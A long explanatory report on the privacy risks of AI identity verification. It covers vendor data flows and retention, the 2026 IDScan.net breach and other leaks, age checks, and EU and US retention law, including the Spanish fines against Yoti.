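# Privacy risks of AI identity verification and the evidence on techniques to limit them

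## How an AI identity check works and what data it uses

Identity verification checks that a person is who they claim to be by comparing them with the one record they claim as theirs, such as a passport. Banks do it before opening an account, governments before paying a benefit, and many websites before letting a visitor in. For a long time, clerks did this in person by comparing the document with the applicant's face. Now an applicant can photograph the document and their own face with a phone, and machine-learning models do most of the checking. Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026), in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, describe remote checks as a standard requirement in banking, government benefits and border control.

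The clerk kept a photocopy at most, whereas an automated check produces images, videos, numerical descriptions of the face, and records of the phone, its location and how its owner handles it. Several companies may gain access to this data. Three techniques for limiting these privacy risks come up repeatedly. Federated learning trains one shared model across several data holders, which send in model updates but keep their raw records. Differential privacy adds random noise to what an organisation releases, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change it. Data minimisation means collecting, sharing and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. In *When AI Meets Identity* (2026), the Canadian digital-identity council DIACC recommended all three for training identity-checking models, but acknowledged that some companies in the sector had begun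 to use them and others only hoped to.

### Opening an account by phone

Suppose someone applies for a bank account, and the bank has hired Entrust to check their identity. Entrust is an American security firm that bought the British verification company Onfido, and it publishes detailed information about its service. Before the camera opens, the bank sends Entrust an identifier for the applicant. Entrust's software in the bank's app also records the phone's IP address (its address on the internet) and derives a city and country from it.

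The applicant then photographs an identity card or passport. The software checks the photo for blur, glare and cropped edges, and asks for another if it finds them. In one version of the service, the phone also records a 1.5-second video of the document. Entrust (2026) states in its privacy notice that the checks do not use the video itself, and that the company stores it so the bank can look at it later. A missing or doctored video raises a flag, though, according to Entrust's *Remote IDV Practice Statement & Security Policy* (2025).

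Next, a classifier identifies the document's type and edition, which determine the fonts and security features it should have. Optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into text, extracts the name, date of birth, document number, nationality and expiry date. Some authenticity tests are simple calculations or comparisons. For example, software can recompute the check digits in the machine-readable zone, the strip of characters at the foot of a passport page, and the zone's contents should match the printed fields. Other tests use image models to look for wrong fonts, a swapped portrait, missing security features, or signs that the applicant photographed a screen or a printout. A trained analyst examines the images when the models flag an anomaly with low confidence or cover a document type poorly. Clean documents and anomalies flagged with high confidence don't go to an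 analyst. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on forged documents, describes the same general order, with automated verification at the end of the pipeline and human review where the case requires it.

If the document has a chip, the phone can read it by radio, using data from the photographed machine-readable zone to unlock it. The chip holds a copy of the personal details, cryptographically signed by the issuing state. Entrust's server checks the signature against the state's certificates. Some chips can also prove that they hold a secret key, which a cloned chip would lack. A valid chip is much better evidence than a photograph, and Entrust skips the visual tests when the chip is valid.

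Visual checks of identity documents can be unreliable on their own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the rules for identity services that federal agencies use. Its latest *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), include a chapter on *Identity Proofing Requirements* that allows document-checking software to accept up to 10 percent of false documents and reject up to 10 percent of genuine ones. The Department of Homeland Security set its own limits when it tested seven commercial systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, using Maryland and California documents and forgeries from its investigators' laboratory. The trade news site Biometric Update, in *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, reported that five of the seven accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too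 many genuine documents. One system rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 percent of the forgeries. The test covered documents from only two states and the organisers withheld the vendors' names, so a bank cannot tell from the results how well its own supplier would perform.

### The selfie, liveness and the face match

The applicant then turns the camera on themselves. Liveness detection checks that a live person, and not a photo, mask or generated video, is in front of the camera. In a passive test, the applicant does nothing extra while models examine the picture for paper texture or screen artefacts. In an active test, the applicant has to move. Entrust's *Facial Similarity reports* include one variant in which the applicant turns their head and another in which they also read three random digits aloud. The spoken variant records sound, so it adds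 an audio track, a transcript and possibly a voiceprint to the file.

Liveness systems can accept impostors or reject genuine users, and vendors tend to advertise only one of these error rates. NIST's rules require that fewer than 7 percent of impostor attacks succeed. In the Homeland Security rally, which tested 18 liveness systems, Identy.io's product had an attack error rate of 0 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The same product wrongly rejected 6 percent of genuine users, while a competitor, Paravision, rejected fewer than 0.5 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a prepared video into the software, so Entrust looks for fake webcams and for emulators, programs that imitate a phone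 on a computer.

Then comes the face match. A neural network converts the selfie into a face template, a list of numbers computed so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. It does the same for the portrait on the document or chip. Entrust's legal documents call the result a "scan of face geometry", and researchers can recover a good deal about a person from it. A common way to compare two templates *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

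s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The system declares a match when *s* reaches a threshold the operator set in advance. The score measures similarity, not the probability of a match. In Entrust's sample output, a score of 0.6512 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as a pass. A higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine customers. NIST requires a threshold at which the software matches two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons and fails to match a person with their own document at most once in 100. The software may not perform more than 25 percent worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole. In the Homeland Security rally, face matching did better than document checking. Biometric Update counted 10 of 16 face-matching systems that met the basic performance thresholds and five that met the stricter goals.

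### Signals from the phone and its owner

During the check, the software also gathers data that the applicant does not knowingly provide. Some of this is contextual data, which describes the circumstances of the check. Entrust's *Device Intelligence* report can include the phone model, operating system and browser, whether the browser is in private mode, the IP address and the network that owns it, any use of a VPN (a service that hides the user's real IP address), latitude and longitude, and the number of earlier checks from the same IP address. A company can use hardware and software details like these to build a device fingerprint, an identifier that lets it recognise the same phone later.

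The rest is behavioural data, which records how a person types, swipes, moves a mouse or holds a phone. Entrust's privacy notice mentions touch and pointer events, time spent on forms, and readings from the accelerometer and gyroscope, which sense how the phone moves and tilts. The *Controller Privacy Policy* of Persona, a competing provider, mentions detecting copying and pasting, which fraudsters often do when working from a list of stolen names. NIST classes typing speed, screen pressure and the angle at which someone holds a phone as biometrics, alongside faces and fingerprints.

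That classification looks reasonable given what Rantahalvari and colleagues found. They made 375 recordings of phone motion, at 50 sensor readings a second, while 30 people took selfies in a commercial verification app. Using roughly four seconds of motion around each selfie, their best classifier told the participants apart with an equal error rate of 1.07 percent, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Everyone used the same phone, sitting down, in one session, so the error rate would probably be higher in ordinary use, and the researchers call for tests across devices and sessions. The same data worked less well for detecting fakes. The detector that let through the fewest simulated attacks still accepted 32 percent of them, although it caught every case in which the phone was lying still.

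Finally, the bank may ask Entrust to check the applicant's name, date of birth, address and national identity number against credit bureau and mobile network operator records, voter and driving-licence registers, and sanctions lists.

### The decision, and who holds what

Entrust summarises all of this in a report marked "Clear" or "Consider", with reasons attached. Jumio (2026), a competing provider, describes combining the results of every step into a final score. Both companies say the decision belongs to the customer, here the bank, which can accept the applicant, refuse them, ask for another attempt or pass the case to its staff. Under the European Banking Authority's *Final Report and Guidelines on the Use of Remote Customer Onboarding Solutions* (2022), a bank that receives evidence too poor for a decision should restart the process or send the applicant to a face-to-face check. Anti-money-laundering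 law also obliges the bank to keep some of the documents and information, even if it would rather delete them, and under the guidelines these records should be time-stamped and readable enough for someone to verify them later.

Others besides the bank hold the applicant's data. Entrust's *Data Privacy* page lists the subcontractors behind each service, and together with the privacy notice it gives a fairly complete picture of where the data goes.

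| Step | Data it creates | What uses the data | Who holds or sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document capture | Photos of the document, sometimes a short video; IP address | Image-quality models | Bank; Entrust; Amazon Web Services as cloud host |
| Reading and authentication | Name, date of birth, document number, portrait, chip data | Document classifier, text recognition, forgery models | The same, plus optional reviewers at outsourcing firms, working from India, Vietnam or Bulgaria |
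| Selfie and liveness | Photo or video, sometimes sound and a transcript | Liveness models | The same, plus Microsoft where software transcribes speech |
| Face match | Two face templates and a score | Face-recognition network | Entrust, which deletes the templates afterwards unless the bank has chosen a service that keeps them |
| Device and behaviour | Device fingerprint, location, touch and motion records | Fraud-risk models | Entrust; a device-recognition company named Fingerprint |
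| Outside records | Name, address, identity number, phone number | Database matching | Depending on the service: Equifax, Experian, Mastercard and others |
| Decision | "Clear" or "Consider", with reasons | The bank's rules and staff | Bank; Entrust |

Entrust runs the check itself on the bank's instructions, which makes it a "processor" under data-protection law. When it uses applicants' data to develop its products, including training its machine-learning models, it becomes a "controller", a company that decides for itself why and how to use the data. Jumio's notice generally describes Jumio as a controller from the start, though it is a processor for certain customers.

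Retention periods, as the companies themselves describe them, vary as much as the legal roles do. Entrust keeps face templates for up to 365 days in services that need them later. Jumio may keep biometric data for up to three years. Persona says it deletes face geometry as soon as the verification is complete. GBG promises in its *Biometrics Notice* not to keep the image beyond the check, but it can store a copy on a client's behalf for a period the client chooses.

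### One template, three uses

Opening the account was a case of verification, a one-to-one comparison between a face and the record the applicant claims as theirs. Identification is a one-to-many search, which compares a face with many records to find out who the person is. Entrust's *Known Faces report* does this to control fraud. It searches for the new applicant's face among those of the bank's earlier applicants, and a match under a different name suggests that one person is opening accounts under several identities. Re-authentication happens when a customer comes back, perhaps to recover a locked account, and the bank wants to know that this is the same person who enrolled. It is also a one-to-one comparison, but with a record that the bank or its supplier has kept. Entrust can store a template for this purpose in an encrypted token, with a copy at the bank or on the customer's phone.

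The same template can serve for all three because in each case software measures the similarity of two lists of numbers and applies a threshold. The uses differ only in which stored lists the software compares against and how strict the threshold is. A file of verified customers can therefore become a searchable gallery without new pictures or a new model, unless the data is deleted or a rule forbids it. According to Entrust's documentation, once a bank deletes an applicant from its account database, a Known Faces search can no longer find that person.

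Searching is also far more prone to error than one-to-one comparison. If software just meets NIST's one-to-one limit of one false match in 10,000 comparisons, a single search of a gallery of 100,000 faces would return ten strangers on average. NIST therefore has a separate limit for searches, under which at most one in 1,000 may wrongly return a match. For a gallery of that size, this allows only about one false match per 100 million comparisons. NIST also forbids a service to refuse someone because of a search result until a person has reviewed it, since the match could be a twin.

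### Where privacy can fail

An applicant can lose privacy at five points in this process.

1. At collection, a company can take more than the check needs. A document video that the checks do not use is a small example.
2. In storage, images and templates can leak, or simply outlast their purpose.
3. In matching, software that has a template to hand can search for a person when it was only supposed to verify them.
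4. In model training, applicants' records become material for a product, and a trained model may retain traces of them.
5. In sharing, data passes to hosts, reviewers, credit bureaus and other banks, each of which is another place where it can go astray.

Federated learning reduces data sharing by letting several institutions train one model without pooling their records. Differential privacy, applied during model training, limits what the finished model can disclose about any single person in the data. Data minimisation limits collection, storage and onward sharing. Matching still requires two templates to compare, whichever of these techniques a company adopts.

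### Identity fraud, payment fraud and money laundering

Much of the evidence on federated learning and differential privacy comes from a related problem, detecting fraudulent payments. Identity fraud means using another person's identity or inventing one, and an identity check is meant to stop it when someone opens an account. Payment fraud happens later, when a thief spends from an existing account or tricks its owner into sending money. Money laundering may involve no false identity, since a launderer can hold a genuine passport, pass every test above, and then move criminal money through the account. Systems that detect payment fraud and laundering work mostly on amounts, times and the links between accounts, so a technique that works well on that data may not work on images of faces.

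The research literature is lopsided in the same way. In *AI-Based Identity Fraud Detection*, Zhang, Gill and colleagues (2025) criticized many existing reviews for covering financial fraud but leaving out identity fraud. They found 1,257 papers from 2020 to 2024 and kept 43 after filtering for relevance and quality.

Studies of payment fraud report their results in a few standard measures, but accuracy is nearly useless because fraud is so rare. If 500 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,500 honest payments raises 450 correct alarms and 995 false ones. Its accuracy is 99.0 percent, which is lower than the 99.5 percent a model would score if it never raised an alarm.

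Recall is the share of fraud that the model catches, here 90 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 450 out of 1,445, or 31 percent. The F1 score combines the two into one number from 0 to 1 by taking their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.31 × 0.90) / (0.31 + 0.90) ≈ 0.46

F1 depends on where the bank sets the alarm threshold. Suppose the bank raises the threshold so that the same model catches only 60 percent of the frauds but flags just 0.1 percent of honest payments. With 300 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, precision rises to 75 percent and F1 to 0.67, even though 150 more frauds get through. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a missed fraud costs compared with a blocked customer, which F1 does not measure.

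To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUPRC. It also runs from 0 to 1, but a model that ranked these payments at random would score about 0.005, the share of payments that are fraudulent, rather than 0.5. An AUPRC of 0.5 would be a hundred times that score.

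## Breaches and audits of verification companies

Of those five points, storage has the clearest public record of harm. Thieves have broken into several archives of identity documents and face images. The largest recent case, which became public in September 2026, involved IDScan.net, a Louisiana company whose software checks identity documents for car-rental firms, cannabis shops, entertainment venues and others.

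### How the IDScan.net breach came to light

According to a *Flash Report* from the security firm ZeroFox, a seller using the name "databroker1" advertised a service called Nexus on the Russian-language crime forum Exploit on 31 August 2026. Nexus sold scans of North American identity documents on the dark web. The seller offered the driving licence of Brian Krebs, an American cybercrime journalist, as a free sample.

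Krebs published the first account of the service the next day on his site, Krebs on Security (2026). The counters on Nexus showed more than 153 million driving licences, 10 million identity cards, three million travel documents and 579,000 medical cards. A blank search returned about 11.5 million pages of around 15 results each, or roughly 170 million records, so the seller probably hadn't invented the total. The licences of the US defence secretary and an assistant director of the FBI were for sale.

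To find the source, Krebs asked more than a dozen friends and relatives whether he could look them up. He found nine, all of whom had been travelling on or close to the date stamped on their images. Several had rented cars from Hertz. Krebs's own scan was timestamped seconds apart from his mother's, and they had handed their licences to a Hertz clerk together. The privacy researcher Zach Edwards hadn't rented a car, but the date on his scan fell during a trip to Las Vegas, where the cannabis dispensary Planet13 had scanned his licence. IDScan.net listed Hertz as a customer and had announced an exclusive agreement with Planet13 in 2022.

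The FBI's New Orleans office opened an investigation on the day Krebs published, and a spokesperson confirmed it two days later, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Investigating Possible Exposure of Millions of American IDs* (2026). Nexus went offline shortly after the article appeared. On 4 September, IDScan.net posted a notice confirming a breach, but the page included an instruction that kept it out of search engines, according to Smalley's *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (2026). By 7 September, at least four proposed class actions were before a federal court in Louisiana, according to eSecurity Planet's *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Driver's License Breach* (2026).

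### How much the thieves took, and for how long

Accounts of the IDScan.net breach differ by a factor of ten on how many people it affected and by at least seven months on how long it lasted. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) described the company's first estimate of the number of people affected, given in a notice to the Illinois attorney general. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reported a filing that listed 13 million people. The company's web page, *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), gives a slightly later start date and no total.

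| Origin of the figures | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's advert, reported by ZeroFox | Over 160 million documents, with about 500,000 more each day | More than a year, still continuing |
| Counters on Nexus, reported by Krebs on Security | 153 million licences, plus over 13 million other documents; nearly 400,000 more licences in one day | None given |
| IDScan.net's notice to Illinois, 17 September, reported by Whittaker | 13 to 15 million people | 1 April to 2 September 2026 |
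| IDScan.net's *Notification of Data Security Incident*, updated 29 September | None given | 4 April to 2 September 2026 |

Nexus counted records and IDScan.net counted people, and a business may scan the same person many times. For both figures to be right, each person would need about 11 licence records on average. That is plausible for regulars at a dispensary, but less so for someone who rents a car once a year. Krebs's search also suggests that there were more people than IDScan.net estimated. The company's estimate of 13 to 15 million is roughly one American adult in 20, yet he found nine of the dozen or so people he looked for. Those people weren't a random sample, since they travel and rent cars, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the estimate. IDScan.net called the estimate preliminary and said it had not seen the complete set of stolen data. According to Whittaker, it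 didn't explain how it had reached the number or say whether it had logs that could settle the question.

The length of the breach is even less certain. The claim that it lasted over a year comes from the seller, who had a product to promote. The scan of Krebs's licence dated from June 2025, but that is when a clerk scanned it, and an intruder who first got in during April 2026 could have found it in storage. Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) and Smalley's *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (2026) both treated the seller's figure as established.

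There is better evidence that the copying went on almost to the end. Edwards went to Las Vegas in August 2026, so his scan was only weeks old when it turned up for sale. The daily rise of nearly 400,000 licences also fits continued copying. IDScan.net advertises more than 21 million checks a month, or about 700,000 a day, so if the rise came entirely from new scans, the thieves were taking more than half of what the company processed. The seller could instead have been uploading older scans in batches.

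IDScan.net says the thieves had access for 151 days, which at 400,000 licences a day would produce only about 60 million. Either they had access for longer than the company believes, or they also copied a large archive of older scans. The second explanation is plausible because the company's software kept everything unless a customer chose otherwise.

### Why the scans were still there

IDScan.net traced the breach to VeriScan, a product that lets a business scan a visitor's document and store the result in IDScan.net's cloud. According to the company's help page, *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?*, new accounts collect everything by default, including high-resolution scans of both sides of the document, and keep it indefinitely. Customers can turn collection off or have records deleted automatically after a period between eight hours and a year. The company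 also writes there that collecting demographic information about visitors can be valuable for retail and marketing.

It isn't clear whether every customer could change the retention default. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, wrote on 2 December that businesses on the cheapest plan could not. The help page now lists automatic deletion for all plans, so the company may have changed its software or its documentation.

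The software has settings that keep much less data. VeriScan deletes images of US military identity cards by default, because federal law restricts copying them. Another help page, *VeriScan*, gives instructions for erasing a visitor's data seconds after the check, for use in states that require it, and lists Nevada as one of them. If Edwards's scan came from the Las Vegas dispensary, either nobody had turned that setting on, the setting failed, or the thieves copied the scan before the software erased it.

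IDScan.net's *Data Processing Addendum*, part of its contract terms, makes customers responsible for obtaining consent and following biometric privacy laws, including their rules on retention. Caesars Entertainment, a casino company that IDScan.net listed as a client, told Krebs that it had not used VeriScan since February 2025 and had not authorised IDScan.net to retain data from its accounts. The people in the scans had no control over the settings, and many had probably never heard of IDScan.net.

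### What the AI did, and what its inputs are worth to a forger

Nothing published suggests that the AI in VeriScan failed. According to the trade magazine SDM, a kiosk built around VeriScan runs more than 400 AI security checks on a document in 8 to 10 seconds and matches a selfie video with the portrait. The thieves took the images used in checks like these. Scanners photograph licences in infrared and ultraviolet as well as visible light, because genuine licences have security features that visible light doesn't show. Some records on Nexus had all three images of both the front and back, which would be much more useful to a thief than a clerk's photocopy.

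Krebs reported that experts warned a forger could use such a set as a template for fakes that pass automated checks. Criminals already buy forgeries to get past these checks. *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico, describes VerifTools, a business that sold counterfeit licences and passports customers could use to pass identity verification. A breach at one verification company can therefore weaken the checks at others, including those that never stored a scan.

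IDScan.net's notice lists names, contact details, dates of birth and document numbers among the data potentially involved, but it doesn't mention photographs or infrared and ultraviolet scans. The company wrote that it was "not aware of any misuse" of the information, although the records had been on sale. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told Krebs that the faces are a danger in themselves, because people who have fled domestic violence or entered witness protection can change their names but can't easily change their appearance enough to defeat modern image matching.

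### Lawmakers' questions

On 23 November, four senators and two representatives, from both parties, wrote to the heads of IDScan.net, Persona, CLEAR, Intellicheck and ID.me. They asked how each company collects, stores, shares and protects personal data, whether it sells any, and whether it had suffered a breach involving government-issued documents in the past year (Otto, 2026, *Bipartisan lawmakers press ID verification companies on Nexus breach*). They urged the companies to look for weaknesses in their systems, to collect, keep and share less data, and to adopt "zero-trust" designs, which check every request for data even when it comes from inside the network. They also warned that the Nexus breach would be hard to remedy "even where no further crime is committed", because stolen credentials are so difficult to track (Maui Now, 2026, *Schatz, colleagues press ID verification companies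 on data privacy practices*).

CLEAR told Otto that its members can delete their data at any time and that it doesn't sell biometric or sensitive personal data. ID.me said it never sells, rents or trades users' personal information. Neither statement included a retention period, the number that would matter most in a breach like this one. Persona declined to comment, and IDScan.net and Intellicheck didn't respond.

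In 2019, a database of unencrypted biometric data belonging to Suprema, a supplier of biometric security systems, was found exposed on the internet. Biometric Update's *Senate committee member seeks CBP and Suprema biometric data security answers* describes a letter from Senator Mark Warner asking who the company's American clients were and what security standards it followed. Suprema said it did not appear that anyone had downloaded sensitive information.

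### Three other leaks

AU10TIX, an Israeli company, verified identities for clients including Uber and TikTok. In June 2024, reporters revealed that login details for an administrator's account had been circulating online for more than a year, and that the account gave access to a logging system with links to people's identity documents. AU10TIX said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the data. The digital-rights group EFF, which is hardly neutral because it is challenging age-verification laws in court, wrote of such archives that "it is simply a matter of when the data will be exposed". The AU10TIX case supports EFF's point that an archive can be left open for a long time without its owner noticing.

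The other two cases date from 2025. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) cites both as signs that third-party age and identity checks attract extortionists. In one, attackers broke into the systems of a customer-service contractor for Discord, a chat platform, and could access images of government identity documents. Discord said that about 70,000 users were affected and that the contractor had used the images to review appeals about age. People whom software wrongly judges to be under age need a way to appeal, and an obvious one is to send a document to a human reviewer. An automated check that keeps no documents itself can therefore still lead to a store of them through appeals.

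Tea, an American app where women share warnings about men they have dated, asked new members for a selfie and, at one time, an identity document. In July 2025, outsiders copied about 13,000 of these pictures from an old storage system that Tea had failed to secure. The leak did not involve a failure of a machine-learning model. Tea had told users that it deleted such images after verification, but later said it had kept the old ones to meet law-enforcement requirements on cyberbullying.

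### Why nobody knows how often this happens

These cases show that people's documents were exposed through a login left online, a contractor's systems and an unsecured store. They don't show how often verification companies lose data, because unnoticed breaches can't be counted. IDScan.net says that intruders were in its cloud for five months and that it learned of them around 1 September from others, including the FBI. Krebs found out because the seller advertised on a forum he could follow and used Krebs's own licence as the sample. If the thief had sold the scans privately, the breach might never have been noticed.

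Official registers also omit some breaches. California requires businesses and public agencies to notify residents when an unauthorised person acquires their unencrypted personal information, according to the California Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches*. If a notice goes to more than 500 Californians, the organisation must also send a sample to the attorney general. The public list consists of these samples, so smaller breaches need not appear. Some notices come from an organisation other than the one breached, so searching only for verification companies' names would miss breaches reported by their customers.

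Fraud is also difficult to trace to a particular breach. A bank that catches someone using a stolen licence scan usually cannot tell which archive it came from, because many businesses may have scanned the same licence. Credit monitoring, which IDScan.net offered to people affected, can alert someone to a new loan in their name but cannot show where the borrower got the document.

### What vendors publish about retention

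In September 2026, The Industry Group, which tracks the market for self-service kiosks, examined the data policies of 26 vendors whose products read identity documents at kiosks, counters and check-in desks. The vendors serve North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Ten published nothing about how long they keep images of documents. Krebs reported that the group found many vendors offer modes that store no image, but that these are typically buried in the documentation or available only on more expensive plans. Craig Keefner, an analyst at the group, blames a market-wide habit of archiving the scan when it could be "a transient input to a yes/no decision".

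The count of ten is based on what vendors disclose, which may differ from what they do. IDScan.net documents its policy of keeping everything, but a vendor that publishes nothing may delete every scan immediately. One group selected the 26 vendors, and they are not a random sample of the industry. The review focuses more on physical scanning points than on the phone checks that banks use, although it did include Persona.

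The group also has a commercial interest in the subject, since Kiosk Manufacturer Association's *Research and Market Reports* lists its report on vendor risk at $99. Kiosk Industry Group, which runs the website that published the review, says it generally reflects the perspective of its editor, Keefner. Still, anyone can check the count against the vendors' own pages, so readers don't need to rely much on his word.

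In November, Smalley reported a social media post in which Krebs said he had found more than two dozen verification companies that store scanned documents, often by default. If he meant the 26 vendors in the review, the review doesn't establish his claim, because ten of them had published nothing about whether they store the documents.

Among companies that do publish their terms, the reason for keeping the data seems to explain much of the variation in retention periods. SheerID verifies that people qualify for offers, for example as students or members of the military. Its *Data retention and privacy settings* describes a default of seven days after review for uploaded documents and 13 months for personal details such as names. Patronscan scans documents at the doors of bars. According to EFF, it keeps details of all customers for 21 days and of flagged customers for up to five years, including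 a photograph and the dates and times they entered particular bars. Checking that someone is old enough to drink takes a moment, but Patronscan needs five years of records because it also helps bars recognise people they have flagged.

### Age checks on adult websites

Age checks make the same data more sensitive because they can connect a person's document or face with what that person looks at. European governments have been requiring these checks for pornography, and many sites use outside companies to run them. Some of these companies ask for a document, often with a selfie. Others use a model to estimate a person's age from their face, without needing to identify them.

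Lavermicocca and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano surveyed 154 adult websites in four European countries and tested whether people could evade the checks they found. On what happens to users' data, they draw mostly on earlier investigations. Those investigations found commercial systems on European pornography sites that streamed selfie videos to external servers, and potentially exposed biometric endpoints, the network addresses where software sends or receives face data. The investigations also found that a checking system and pornography sites were under shared corporate control. That weakens the main argument for using an outside company, which is that the site never learns who its visitors are and the checker never learns what they watch.

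Some providers that advertised themselves as "privacy-first" had put third-party trackers and advertising identifiers into their apps and the code they supply to websites. An advertising identifier is a number that lets companies recognise the same phone across different apps. A tracking company that receives one during an age check may be able to connect the check with the phone's other activity, even if it never sees the user's ID document or face. A similar leak from a bank's identity check would reveal little, since nearly everyone has a bank account, but for visitors to a pornography site it could be embarrassing or worse.

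Lavermicocca and colleagues illustrate the risk with older breaches. In 2015, attackers exposed the sexual preferences, relationship status and other data of about 36 million users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. A 2016 breach at FriendFinder Network exposed more than 412 million accounts. People could often sign up for such sites under a false name, which gave them some protection that a leaked passport scan would remove.

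Outside testers can run an age check on their own phones, record the connections it makes, and see which companies' servers receive the data, but they can't tell from this whether a provider deletes a selfie video a minute later or keeps it for a year. Lavermicocca and colleagues write that most providers lack audited guarantees about how long they keep data, how much they collect, or whether they link it with other records. They add that outsiders have difficulty verifying promises such as immediate deletion, which depend on every company in the supply chain behaving correctly.

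## What the law requires, and how regulators and courts have applied it

The law governs how long companies that check identities keep the results. If the bank in the earlier example is in an EU country, then once the account is open, the bank or its supplier holds an image of the applicant's passport, a selfie, a face template, records of the phone and how its owner handled it, and a risk score. Anti-money-laundering law requires the bank to be able to prove years later that it checked its customer. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires it to collect only the personal data its purpose needs and to keep that data no longer than necessary.

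The table sets out how these duties apply to each item under EU law as of December 2026.

| Item | What makes the bank keep it | What makes the bank delete it | Where the duties conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport image | Anti-money-laundering law, for at least five years after the customer leaves | The same law, when the period ends | The image can outlive the passport by decades |
| Selfie | No EU rule names it, but a bank needs evidence that the check took place | GDPR minimisation and storage limits | How much evidence is enough |
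| Face template | No EU rule | GDPR, once the match is done, unless a further use has its own legal basis | Hardly at all, though keeping it is useful for catching repeat fraudsters |
| Device and behaviour data | Anti-money-laundering law, if the bank used it to assess a suspicion | GDPR storage limits, with no fixed period | Fraud teams benefit from long histories |
| Risk score | The same | The same | The customer's right to an explanation, against the secrecy of suspicion reports |

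### The passport image

The passport scan has the clearest retention rule. Under the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, national laws make a bank keep a copy of the documents and information it used to check a customer until five years after the customer leaves. Countries may add up to five more years, and Spain requires ten in total. If someone in Spain opened an account at 20 and closed it at 60, the bank would hold the scan until they were 70, about 40 years after the passport expired.

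The GDPR does not override this duty. A legal obligation is one of its grounds for processing personal data, and the right to erasure does not cover records that a law requires. But the anti-money-laundering directive prohibits using the data for other purposes, such as commercial ones. Suppliers like Entrust, which trains its own models on applicants' data, would need a separate legal basis to train on images that a bank collected under its anti-money-laundering duty, and it is hard to see which one would fit.

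From 10 July 2027, an EU regulation that applies directly in every member state will replace most of these rules. It keeps the five-year period and allows longer retention only where an authority requires it in a particular case. It also lets a bank keep a reference to the information instead of a copy, if the bank can produce the information immediately and nobody can alter it. A bank that verifies customers through a government's electronic identity scheme could use this option, but one that relies on photographed passports would have little to refer to except the photographs.

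American banks have a lighter duty. The federal customer identification rule requires them to keep the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number for five years after the account closes. They need only record the identity document's type, number, place of issue and dates. A US bank could therefore delete every licence image after the check and still comply with that rule.

Data minimisation applies before a company stores anything. On 26 March 2026, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that merely asking for personal data counts as processing it, according to *Latest developments in digital law and technological innovation* (2026), a newsletter from Garrigues, a law firm that acted in the case. On that reasoning, a company that demands a document it does not need can't fix the breach by deleting the image quickly.

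### The selfie and the face template

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. A selfie in a bank's files is therefore ordinary personal data, but the template that a neural network makes from it to compare with the passport portrait is biometric data. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considers that this covers one-to-one verification as well as one-to-many searches.

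Companies usually rely on the exception for explicit consent. The person must have a real choice, so a bank needs to offer another route, such as a branch visit, without penalising people who take it. A bank's main alternative is to rely on a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains safeguards. From 2027, the anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks process special categories of data, including biometric data, where strictly necessary to prevent money laundering. A bank would still have to show why it could not check identity adequately without a face template.

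EU anti-money-laundering law doesn't list the template among the records to keep. The template would also be poor evidence, because an auditor can compare a selfie with a passport portrait but can't judge a list of numbers. There is a stronger case for keeping the selfie, since the European Banking Authority's guidelines call for records that let someone verify the check later. If a bank keeps the template to search for repeat applicants, that is a second purpose, and consent to the first check doesn't cover it.

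### Four decisions against providers and their clients

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applied these rules to Yoti, a British company that offers a digital identity app and age checks, and fined it €950,000. According to PPC Land's *Spain fines Yoti €950,000 over biometric data and consent failures*, €500,000 was for unlawful processing of biometric data under Article 9, €200,000 for invalid consent to research and development, and €250,000 for how long Yoti kept data. Biometric Update's *Spain's AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations* reported that the authority gave the company six months to show that it had corrected all three problems.

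Yoti appealed the decision to Spain's National Court. It also withdrew its app from Spanish app stores on 10 September 2026, saying that compliance would force it to offer a non-biometric option it considers less secure (MLex's *Yoti pulls Spanish ID app after €950,000 fine over processing biometric data* (2026)). AVPA, the trade body for age-verification providers, objected that the ruling would stop any app from making a biometric the only way to confirm that the stored identity belongs to its user. It was concerned that this would also weaken the digital identity wallet that every EU country has to offer (Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator’s biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme*). The security objection has some weight, since a thief will choose the weakest route. But it is an argument for making the alternative strong, and the consent rule contains no exception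 for cases where the alternative is inconvenient.

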